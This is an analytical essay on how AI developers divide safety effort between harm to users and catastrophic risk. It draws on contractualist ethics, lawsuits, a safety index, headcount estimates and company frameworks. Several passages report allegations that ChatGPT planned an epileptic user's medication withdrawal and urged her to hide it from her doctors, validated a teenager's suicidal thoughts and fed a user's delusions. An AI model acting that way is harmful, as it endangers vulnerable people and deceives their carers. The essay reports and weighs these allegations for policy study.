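The lawsuit in that report concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule that cut her medication to zero in about 25 days, and that it urged her to hide this from her doctors. They also point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models firmly forbid reproducing copyrighted text, but give less authority to the guidance on medical advice. They argue that the company could have made both limits equally firm. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model is no longer available.

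Because users rely on the company's service, they have a claim on the company that strangers lack. They can expect the service to be about as safe as the company led them to believe, but they aren't obviously entitled to every further improvement the safety staff could make.

The developer's profit and users' consent are weaker reasons to favor users. A company that profits from a risky product should pay to make it safer, but money from users also funds the models that endanger everyone else, so the company owes them protection too. Consent, if it matters, strengthens the claims of strangers, because they never agreed to the risk of catastrophe, while users chose the product and benefit from it.

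The developer also knows more about the danger than its users do. It can see how often its model gives bad answers, while each user sees only their own conversations. Users who don't know about a risk haven't accepted it. However, outsiders know even less about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so this argument applies to both classes of harm. Publishing test results would also narrow this gap in knowledge without requiring many staff.

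### People in danger whom the developer can identify

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished identified lives from statistical ones. A community may spend a fortune to rescue one trapped miner, yet refuse a smaller sum for a safety measure that would save several miners who can't yet be identified. Developers face both situations, because most of their users face a very small risk of harm, but a few say directly that they want to die.

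The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT had his age and that he had asked it about ending his life 23 days before his death. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their complaint that nobody warned them. If these allegations are accurate, OpenAI could have concentrated on one person when he most needed help. Safety work is more effective when a developer knows who is in danger, so on any view that counts expected deaths, there is already a reason to help that person first.

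The same reason can apply to people who don't use the company's products. OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 for violating its policies on violent content, but decided that the conversations did not show the imminent and credible risk that would justify telling the police. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the province of British Columbia is suing the company for negligence. The victims' claims don't depend on whether they used ChatGPT. Their deaths fit neither of the two classes, since they were not injuries to the user and eight deaths are far from a global catastrophe. If a developer has only a user team and a catastrophe team, neither might be responsible for such cases.

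### Comparing claims one person at a time

Contractualism offers the strongest argument that some claims should not be added together. As Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, T. M. Scanlon's version holds that an action is right only if it is allowed by a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. People can object on their own behalf but cannot combine their complaints. One death therefore outweighs any number of mild headaches, because nobody with a headache has as strong a complaint as the person who would die.

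On partially aggregative views, smaller harms can be added together and weighed against a larger one if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran, 2022) gives the example of saving ten people from quadriplegia instead of one person from death. Headaches are too minor to be counted against a death in this way.

Both of the developer's problems involve deaths, so severity alone can't decide between them. The difference lies mainly in the probabilities, and contractualists disagree about how to treat those. The philosopher Johann Frick judges each person's claim by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome (ex ante). Others judge claims by the harm that people actually suffer (ex post). Rüger sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

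- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 protects 999,000 children completely and fails 1,000 others, whose names the doctors already know.

If life in full health is worth 10 to a child and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for every child. Frick prefers it to Vaccine 1 because it gives each child a better prospect. Vaccine 3 is the worst, because 1,000 children would face certain death. Vaccine 1 is best when judged by outcomes, because at least one child would almost certainly die under either of the others.

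A chatbot that refuses all medical questions resembles Vaccine 1, because every user loses something. One that answers them well but makes rare, unforeseeable mistakes resembles Vaccine 2, and Frick's argument would permit it if each user's prospects were better with it. But if the mistakes fall mainly on people whose messages show that they are in danger, the choice is closer to Vaccine 3. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* cites a *New York Times* review according to which Wan expressed concern about reducing her medication at least 158 times. A company could hardly tell her family that her prospects had been better with the product throughout.

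### A one-in-a-million risk for everyone

Suppose that 100 million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 100 whether the risks are independent, like separate conversations that go wrong, or all depend on one event, like a catastrophe. The table compares the strongest individual claim to protection in each case with the claims of 100 known people who will otherwise die. It follows Curran in discounting ex post claims by the probability of the harm.

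| Who is at risk | What happens without protection | Strongest claim ex ante | Strongest claim ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people, independently | About 100 die | A millionth of a death | Almost a whole death |
| 100 million people, together | All die, or nobody does | A millionth of a death | A millionth of a death |
| 100 known people | 100 die | A whole death | A whole death |

Ex ante, nobody in either group of 100 million has a strong claim. Ex post, the independent risks count almost as much as the deaths of known people, because someone will almost certainly die, though nobody can say who. The shared risk still counts for very little, because probably no one will die.

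Some ex post views do not discount in this way. Zameska describes contractualism as counting every outcome at full value, however improbable. A possible death in a catastrophe then counts as much as a certain death, which avoids favouring users but makes ordinary activities very hard to justify. In Curran's example of a flight path over an island, the islanders' complaint about a possible crash would outweigh any convenience to travellers if it were not discounted. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues more generally that principles that truly avoid adding up harms would rule out all action if applied to everyday risks.

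The ex ante view has a different problem. Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one box weaker than the rest. A bystander must let him either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, scarring those hostages and lowering their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected wellbeing is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's ex ante view the bystander should let the person in the weak box die. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should matter so much.

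This would give a developer an incentive not to find out which users are in danger, since those users' claims would be weaker if nobody could identify them. Frick accepts ignorance as a justification when finding out would be a greater burden than anyone can reasonably expect. That justification is weak for a company that already scans conversations for signs of crisis.

### The same reasoning for the invented developer

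Suppose the developer has 100 million users. Its product causes 100 expected user deaths a year, so the average user faces a one-in-a-million risk from it each year. As in an earlier example, one in ten of the catastrophe's victims would be a user. That makes 90 expected user deaths, so the average user faces almost the same risk from the catastrophe. A selfish user would therefore want a good deal of work on both.

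The average is misleading because some users are in much more danger than others. Suppose that 90 of the 100 deaths would occur among 90,000 users whose conversations show they are in crisis, so that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The other ten deaths would be spread over almost 100 million users, whose risk from the product is about 1 in 10 million. A catastrophe is about nine times as likely to kill these users, so most users would have reason to want the developer to work mainly on catastrophic risk.

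Contractualism therefore gives the developer a strong reason to protect users in crisis, but little reason to favour users in general. Even the priority for users in crisis can be excessive. Suppose the last person on the crisis team prevents only 0.1 deaths a year, which lowers each of those 90,000 users' risk by about 1 in 900,000. Working on catastrophic risk, the same person would prevent 1.1 expected deaths, but lower the average person's risk by only about 1 in 7 billion. A contractualist who compared people's prospects one by one would keep that person on the crisis team, although moving them would prevent eleven times as many expected deaths.

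Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, rejects lexical priority for identified people because it would mean sacrificing any number of statistical lives to save one known person. Heikkinen reports that Frick avoids this problem by treating the strongest individual claim as only one part of what makes an action right. Total harm also matters, and a large enough difference in it can decide the case. Frick's contractualism then supports giving limited extra weight to users in crisis.

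### Whether millions of small claims add up

Curran tests these views on a choice similar to the developer's. A philanthropist named Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or for AI safety research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 people in expectation.

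Curran argues that someone sceptical about adding up claims should still pay for the treatment. Ex ante, each patient would avoid almost certain death, while each citizen's risk would fall by only 1 in 2 million. Ex post, either 100 million people die or none do. No possible outcome has 50 deaths, so Arthur cannot tell the patients that he let them die because he expected others to survive.

On a partially aggregative view, the citizens' claims could count together if they were relevant to the patients' claims. Under a test Curran proposes, a person's claim is relevant only if they could permissibly refuse to bear their own harm to spare someone else the larger one. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. He must cross to help, despite a tiny chance that a car will hit him. Since he may not refuse that risk, tiny risks of death are not relevant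 to a nearly certain death.

This is a serious argument for helping the ten patients, but the developer's choice is often less stark. Few of its users are as close to death as the patients, and its staff prevent only some of the deaths. As with probability thresholds, the result also depends on what counts as one decision. A risk of 1 in 9 million from one developer in one year seems negligible, but ten such developers over 50 years would give each person a risk of about 1 in 18,000.

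The argument is a stronger objection to putting future generations first. A manager who used a zero discount rate found that the expected loss from extinction was a million future lives a year, far more than any harm to users. Heikkinen replies that coming into existence may benefit a person, but less than escaping extreme poverty would, and that anti-aggregative views do not let a vast number of weaker claims outweigh a stronger one. Curran reaches a similar conclusion even if future people have the same standing as present ones, because current projects can only slightly improve each future person's prospects. Curran defends the same position in *Longtermism and aggregation*, and *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* concludes that contractualism and longtermism are largely incompatible.

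The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that ordinary moral restrictions give way when enough is at stake. For example, most people would lie to a murderer to save ten lives. Heikkinen replies that in such cases each person saved has at least as strong a claim as the person wronged. By contrast, letting one person die so that nobody ever broke a fingernail again would seem wrong, however many broken nails it prevented.

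Heikkinen still thinks longtermists do better to argue against these views than to accommodate them. Curran also admits that the reasoning would rule out many current efforts to reduce the risk of natural disasters, and suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently capture both intuitions. The hypothetical catastrophe would kill people who are alive now, so a developer can't dismiss it as a concern only for longtermists.

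### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Courts are now considering what chatbot makers owe their users in particular cases. In 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies this and argues, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, that his misuse of the product caused or contributed to any harm.

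*Raine v. OpenAI* is one of several cases that a San Francisco court is handling together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the eight cases in the original request. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four allege that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The number of cases has since grown. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 complaints from 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The private claims that week included product liability, negligence and manslaughter, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

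The reported rulings have mostly settled procedural questions, and none of those described here decides what OpenAI owed the people who died. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, to continue alongside her estate's suit in state court. Both suits allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions. The judge reasoned that the chatbot's role in her death and its role in his are not necessarily the same question, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In November, OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss claims by survivors and victims' families over a university shooting (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). In December, a California judge ordered OpenAI to make most of the Tumbler Ridge conversations public.

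Part of the dispute is whether a chatbot is a product, since traditional product liability law doesn't cover services. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service. The article interprets an earlier ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against another chatbot maker, as treating the chatbot as a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the ruling left the question open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

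If the plaintiffs win, liability will push developers towards work on user harm, because they will have to pay for more of that harm. It can't do the same for catastrophic risk, because compensation for 9 million deaths, at $10 million a life, would be $90 trillion, which no company could pay. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* also argues that Frick's view, ex ante contractualism, cannot explain why the victims of permissible risks deserve compensation. On that view, nobody has a complaint if everyone's prospects were good, but most people think that a company still owes something to those who were unlucky.

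The attorneys general have not put one class of harm first. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the states' complaints accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, and include allegations about suicides, dangerous medical advice and autonomous agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa's allegations include a separate count about how OpenAI tests such agents.

### Laws that apply to both

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. To let such a chatbot talk to users, an operator must maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

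SB 53 covers developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, for example when a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A hundred suicides after separate conversations would not count as a single incident, so the two laws cover largely different harms.

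The European Union's AI Act imposes both kinds of duty. It bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses such as those due to age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm. It also requires the providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

| Law | Main duty on user harm | Main duty on catastrophic risk | Sanctions |
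|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Protocol on suicide and self-harm | None | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California SB 53 | None | Published plan and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Ban on harmful manipulation | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover, or €35 million if higher, for banned practices, and 3% or €15 million for duties on general-purpose models |

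The different penalties don't create an order of priority. A company that breaks SB 243 can't defend itself by showing that its staff were busy complying with SB 53, or the other way round. If the invented developer needs eight of its 100 people to meet its duties on user harm and 12 to meet those on catastrophic risk, it can't legally assign all 100 to either problem. It can divide only the other 80 as it chooses.

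### What kind of rule this supports

These arguments justify much less than a strict priority for users. The developer may also cause a catastrophe, which would harm its users along with people who never agreed to the risk. A strict priority would also put work that barely helps any user ahead of work that would save many more lives elsewhere.

A guaranteed minimum of protection for users fits the strongest arguments better. Users in crisis are at much higher risk than other people, the company can often identify them, and it has invited them to rely on its product. They therefore have a claim to competent protection, such as a model that doesn't encourage self-harm and a working system for responding when they are in danger. The developer should provide this even if the same staff could prevent somewhat more expected deaths by doing other work. A similar argument supports a minimum for catastrophic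 risk, because the company owes it to people who cannot avoid a danger to at least test for it and keep it under control.

Above those minimums, reliance may justify some extra weight for users. If the developer counted each user death twice, user harm would have a weight of 200 against 900 for catastrophe, and the proportional rule would assign it 18 of the 100 staff. An equal split would require counting each user death as nine times as bad as a death in the catastrophe, which seems far too high when the developer would share responsibility for both.

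## How developers divide the effort today

No major developer appears to publish separate budgets for user harm and catastrophic risk. Outsiders can read the companies' safety frameworks and research papers, count job titles, and watch how products change after something goes wrong. They can't see how many people work on each class of harm, how much computing power those people get, or which projects managers turned down. Managers may lack good figures too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers start tracking how researchers spend their time, partly to find out whether automated research speeds up AI capabilities more than safety.

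### What the safety index grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators of safety practice. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven independent experts then graded the companies from A to F in six domains, although not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. No company got more than a C+ overall.

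Two of the domains come close to the two classes of harm:

| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Z.ai | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F |
| Meta | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

All seven companies that avoided an F for current harms did worse on existential safety. The experts compared each company with a fixed standard, and a company can work hard on a problem and still fall far short, so the lower grades don't show that these companies neglect catastrophic risk in favour of their users. Nobody yet knows how to control an AI that is much more capable than its makers, while developers have plenty of practice at making models do well on standard safety tests. If the invented developer assigned 80 of its 100 staff to catastrophic risk and 20 to user harm,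 it could still get a D for existential safety and a B for current harms.

The two domains also measure different things. The experts judged current harms mainly by how models behave, using benchmark scores and records of serious incidents, and existential safety by preparation, such as a company's strategy, its published research and its monitoring of models that its own staff use. The current-harms domain also includes watermarks on AI-generated material and military contracts, which have little to do with injury to users. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute agrees that it probably understates the problem.

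Some of the index's findings are better evidence of effort than its grades. None of the companies had run controlled trials of whether the flagship models in the index helped people do dangerous things. OpenAI said that outside experts finished testing its model only after many of its staff had begun using it. A company could fix either problem by assigning more people or accepting a longer delay.

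### Headcounts and other partial figures

The institute asked companies in its survey how many full-time technical staff their safety research teams had, and whether each team worked on immediate product safety or longer-term research. Five of the nine companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" people in a team that works on product safety. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects without saying how many people worked on them. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without numbers, and Google DeepMind's entry is blank.

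None of the eight items on OpenAI's list is specifically about users in distress. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the question gave examples such as dangerous-capability tests and interpretability, and OpenAI described its mental-health work elsewhere in the survey.

After the companies declined to provide safety headcounts, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so at most about 3.4% worked full time on safety.

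The estimates could be too high or too low. Glass.ai counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", as well as temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward, some of whom may do little safety work. It also missed anyone whose public profile didn't mention safety work. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff was much too low because people throughout the company work on safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, but none of the three companies provided a better one.

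Even an accurate headcount wouldn't show how the companies divide their effort. Glass.ai counted people who align models with human values, keep systems secure or try to prevent chatbots from driving users into psychosis, and the column gives only totals. Headcounts can also be a poor guide to results. Olson reports that one person wrote most of the long document of moral guidelines that Anthropic uses for its model Claude. That document presumably affects how Claude treats both distressed users and would-be terrorists.

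Figures for computing power and money have similar problems. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it devotes between 6% and 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task. That figure leaves out other safety work, and Anthropic didn't divide it by type of harm.

According to OpenAI's survey answers, the company is spending $2 million on grants for independent research into AI and mental health, and its non-profit foundation has promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. The 500-fold difference doesn't measure how much more OpenAI cares about catastrophe, because the $2 million leaves out the salaries of everyone who works on ChatGPT's answers, and the $1 billion comes from a $25 billion commitment that also covers curing diseases. OpenAI's examples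 of resilience work also extend to harm to users, since they include a link to the launch of the Youth AI Safety Institute, whose testers criticised ChatGPT's answers to teenagers in crisis.

### The 20 percent that OpenAI promised

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known public promise to reserve a share of resources for safety. It created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to that date, to be used over four years. This was a proportional commitment to one kind of catastrophic risk, and it included no share for work on user harm.

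The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024, its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI moved its work into the company's wider research, as Goldman (2024) reported, citing Bloomberg. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never got close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for the specialised chips used to train and run models. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check the exact amount, but OpenAI has never published figures showing that it kept the promise.

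The vagueness of the promise was part of the trouble. According to Quartz, one source said that OpenAI never settled whether the team should get 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. OpenAI also promised a share of the computing power it had in 2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the team would get 20% of the total in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth under the more generous reading, and 5% falling to about 0.6% under the other. A developer that wants outsiders to trust a proportional rule therefore has to state what total the share is taken from, what period it covers and who will check it.

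### Gates for dangerous capabilities

Companies have been more specific about when they will hold back a model. Their frameworks for catastrophic risk resemble threshold lexical rules. If a model becomes able to help cause a disaster, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before releasing it, however useful it would be.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "Critical" level if it could open up new ones. Severe harm includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

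Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. Before releasing a model that reaches one, the company has to review the case that it has reduced the danger to an acceptable level. The framework now also covers manipulation and AI systems that work against their developers' intentions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally had the clearest gate. If a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, Anthropic had to strengthen its protections against misuse and against theft of the model. If it couldn't do so in time, it had to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced these protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model could give such help.

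In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0 of the policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy still requires Anthropic to publish reports on its models' risks and plans for reducing them. But only one company can be well ahead of all the others at a time, so if every developer adopted the same condition, at most one would have to consider pausing, and in a close race none would.

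Anthropic defends its retreat by arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. That argument is reasonable if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, as in the race model. But one Future of Life Institute reviewer thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their commitments to pause. For instance, OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first say publicly that it is doing so and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

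The reviewers also found that companies rarely express their thresholds as numbers, so outsiders can't easily tell when a model has crossed one. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement. These thresholds may still greatly affect what companies do, but they leave managers considerable discretion when a delay would be most expensive.

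A gate that doesn't cover user harm can still reduce the effort spent on it. Suppose the invented developer needs 40 people to finish its safeguards against biological misuse before a planned release, and has 30 working on them. It can delay the release, hire ten more people, or move ten from work on user harm. If no comparable gate protects users, moving the ten will often be the easiest option. The framework formally gives catastrophic risk priority over the release, but in practice it may also give catastrophic risk priority over user harm.

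### Weapons requests and suicidal users

Developers also treat the two dangers differently inside the product. When someone asks for help with a biological weapon, the model should refuse. Anthropic also uses constitutional classifiers, separate systems that screen questions and answers for dangerous material. A refusal may annoy a biology student with an innocent question, but it rarely does much harm.

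A refusal could make things worse for a suicidal user, because it might leave the person alone at the worst moment. The Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* describes what companies do instead. The partnership, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with outside groups, held a workshop in March 2026 with developers, clinicians, researchers and people who had experienced such crises. It identified six common types of response, ranging from giving a crisis line's number to therapeutic techniques such as grounding, which helps people calm down by directing their attention to the present.

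The workshop also identified many unsolved problems. A chatbot has to show that it takes someone's feelings seriously without agreeing with their delusions. Some users would rather talk to the AI than to a human. Clinicians wrote their guidance for conversations between people, and nobody knows how well it transfers to a chatbot that someone may use for hours every night. Laws in different places can contradict each other or lack good evidence to support them.

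Detection is also difficult, because no assessment is good at predicting who will attempt suicide. Even identifying people in distress produces many false alarms. Suppose a system catches 90% of users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of users show such signs, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, then among 100,000 users:

- 150 show signs of suicidal planning, and the system flags 135 of them.
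- 99,850 do not, and the system flags about 1,000 of them.

Only about one in eight flagged users is actually at risk. That may be accurate enough to justify showing every flagged user a crisis number, but not calling the police or a relative. Looking for rare would-be terrorists poses the same statistical problem, but there a false alarm usually leads only to a refused answer.

These differences are a good reason to treat the two dangers differently, and they explain why a company can have a simple rule against weapons instructions but only a set of techniques for responding to people in crisis. But they don't justify having no gate for user harm. A developer could promise not to release any model that handles simulated crises worse than the one it replaces.

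OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests now include simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional dependence, in which each of the model's replies affects what the simulated user says next. These conversations can reveal problems that appear only after many messages. OpenAI publishes the results, but its description of the tests to the Future of Life Institute doesn't specify a score that a model has to reach.

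### How companies respond to events

Without budgets to compare, the changes developers make after a scandal or accident give some indication of their priorities. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. That September, the month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, it introduced parental controls, which can notify parents when their teenager may be in danger. It also set up an expert council on wellbeing. In February 2026, it announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted person for the company to notify if the user seemed to need support.

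The timing suggests that bad publicity and lawsuits led OpenAI to do more work on user harm, though some of that work may already have been under way. It isn't clear how many people moved to it or what they did before. New features don't guarantee better answers, as tests of ChatGPT's version for teenagers showed.

Anthropic reports that in August 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That is more than Glass.ai's estimate of Anthropic's entire safety staff, although many of the engineers may do work that Glass.ai wouldn't have counted. Better security makes it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model, while privacy mainly protects users. Because the engineers came from product development, Anthropic could increase this work without taking anyone from the teams that deal with user harm or catastrophic risk. In a company with thousands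 of employees, someone assigned to catastrophic risk would often otherwise have worked on a new feature.

### Reorganised and disbanded teams

OpenAI has closed or rearranged several safety teams since Superalignment. In September 2024, it created a Mission Alignment team of six or seven people. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reported that the company later disbanded the team and reassigned its members, which a spokesperson confirmed. Part of the team's purpose was to explain the company's goals to staff and the public, according to Dataconomy, so its closure should not be counted as the loss of another research team on catastrophic risk.

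The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report, according to an update to the original story in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), but the newspaper didn't withdraw it. An OpenAI spokesperson said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

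According to both accounts, senior staff in different teams are now responsible for different dangers, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The disagreement over whether the team still exists may therefore be partly about terminology. But the arrangement could affect how the company divides its effort. A single team can compare biological and cyber risks and move people between them, while separate teams may each try to keep their own staff, and Jain would have to compare the risks instead.

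Earlier that month, OpenAI had put safety and research under one executive while its previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) and *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). Safety staff may influence a model more easily if they work closely with the people who build it. But an executive responsible for both safety and research has more reason to give way on safety when a research deadline approaches. Outsiders cannot infer from either effect how many people work on user harm.

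### What corporate researchers publish

Research papers are easier to count than staff. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and colleagues started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They identified 1,178, about one in eight, as being on safety and reliability, and compared the work of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities.

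Strauss and colleagues found that the companies increasingly concentrated on work before a model's release, especially alignment, testing and evaluation, and paid less attention than before to problems that appear in use, such as bias. They also found large gaps in research on medicine, finance, misinformation, and features that make products persuasive or addictive. They recommend giving outside researchers more data on how people use AI systems, since a company that keeps this data private controls what others can learn from it.

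This is some of the best evidence that corporate research neglects harm to users, but it has two important limits. First, some work done before release also protects users, so it can't all be counted as work on catastrophic risk. Alignment methods, for example, can stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. Second, companies have little reason to publish everyday product work. Someone who spends a year improving crisis replies in twenty languages may never write a paper about it, while interpretability researchers normally publish their work.

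### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics think that companies and governments talk about catastrophe at the expense of people AI is hurting now. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticised made a version of this argument. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They then asked the participants how worried they were about different risks.

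Throughout the experiments, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Reading about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments were large, so this is fairly strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern and that headlines about catastrophe use it up.

But people can worry about both dangers at once, while a company has to divide its staff's time. An engineer who spends Monday testing for biological risks can't spend it improving replies to users in crisis. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Their results bear on company budgets only indirectly. If voters keep caring about present harms, politicians and courts will probably keep pressing companies to deal with them.

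Work on catastrophic risk crowds out work on user harm inside a company only if it takes people or computing power from that work, or receives new resources that would otherwise have gone to it. The shift that Strauss and colleagues found in published research is consistent with this, but it could also have happened while both kinds of work grew. Anthropic's transfer of engineers shows that a company can take people from product development instead. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to tell which happens more often.

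Former employees have criticised AI developers over both harm to users and catastrophic risk. When the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026, she warned that advertising in ChatGPT would encourage the company to maximise engagement and make people more dependent on the chatbot. In the same week, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter that referred to wider dangers to the world, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Both described pressure to put other aims ahead of their company's principles.

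David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned later in the year and said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. The blogger thezvi notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson worries mostly about ordinary failures, not existential risk. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained instead that leading companies are racing towards AI that improves itself without an adequate plan for keeping control. Another reviewer thought the companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and are out of touch with real risks, including deaths.

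These criticisms are compatible, because a developer that gives most of its people and computing power to making better models could neglect both users and catastrophic risk. The headcount estimate, despite its faults, is some evidence that this happens. If so, a critic who wants more work on user harm should look first at the product budget, because taking people from a small team on catastrophic risk would free few staff and might do a lot of harm.

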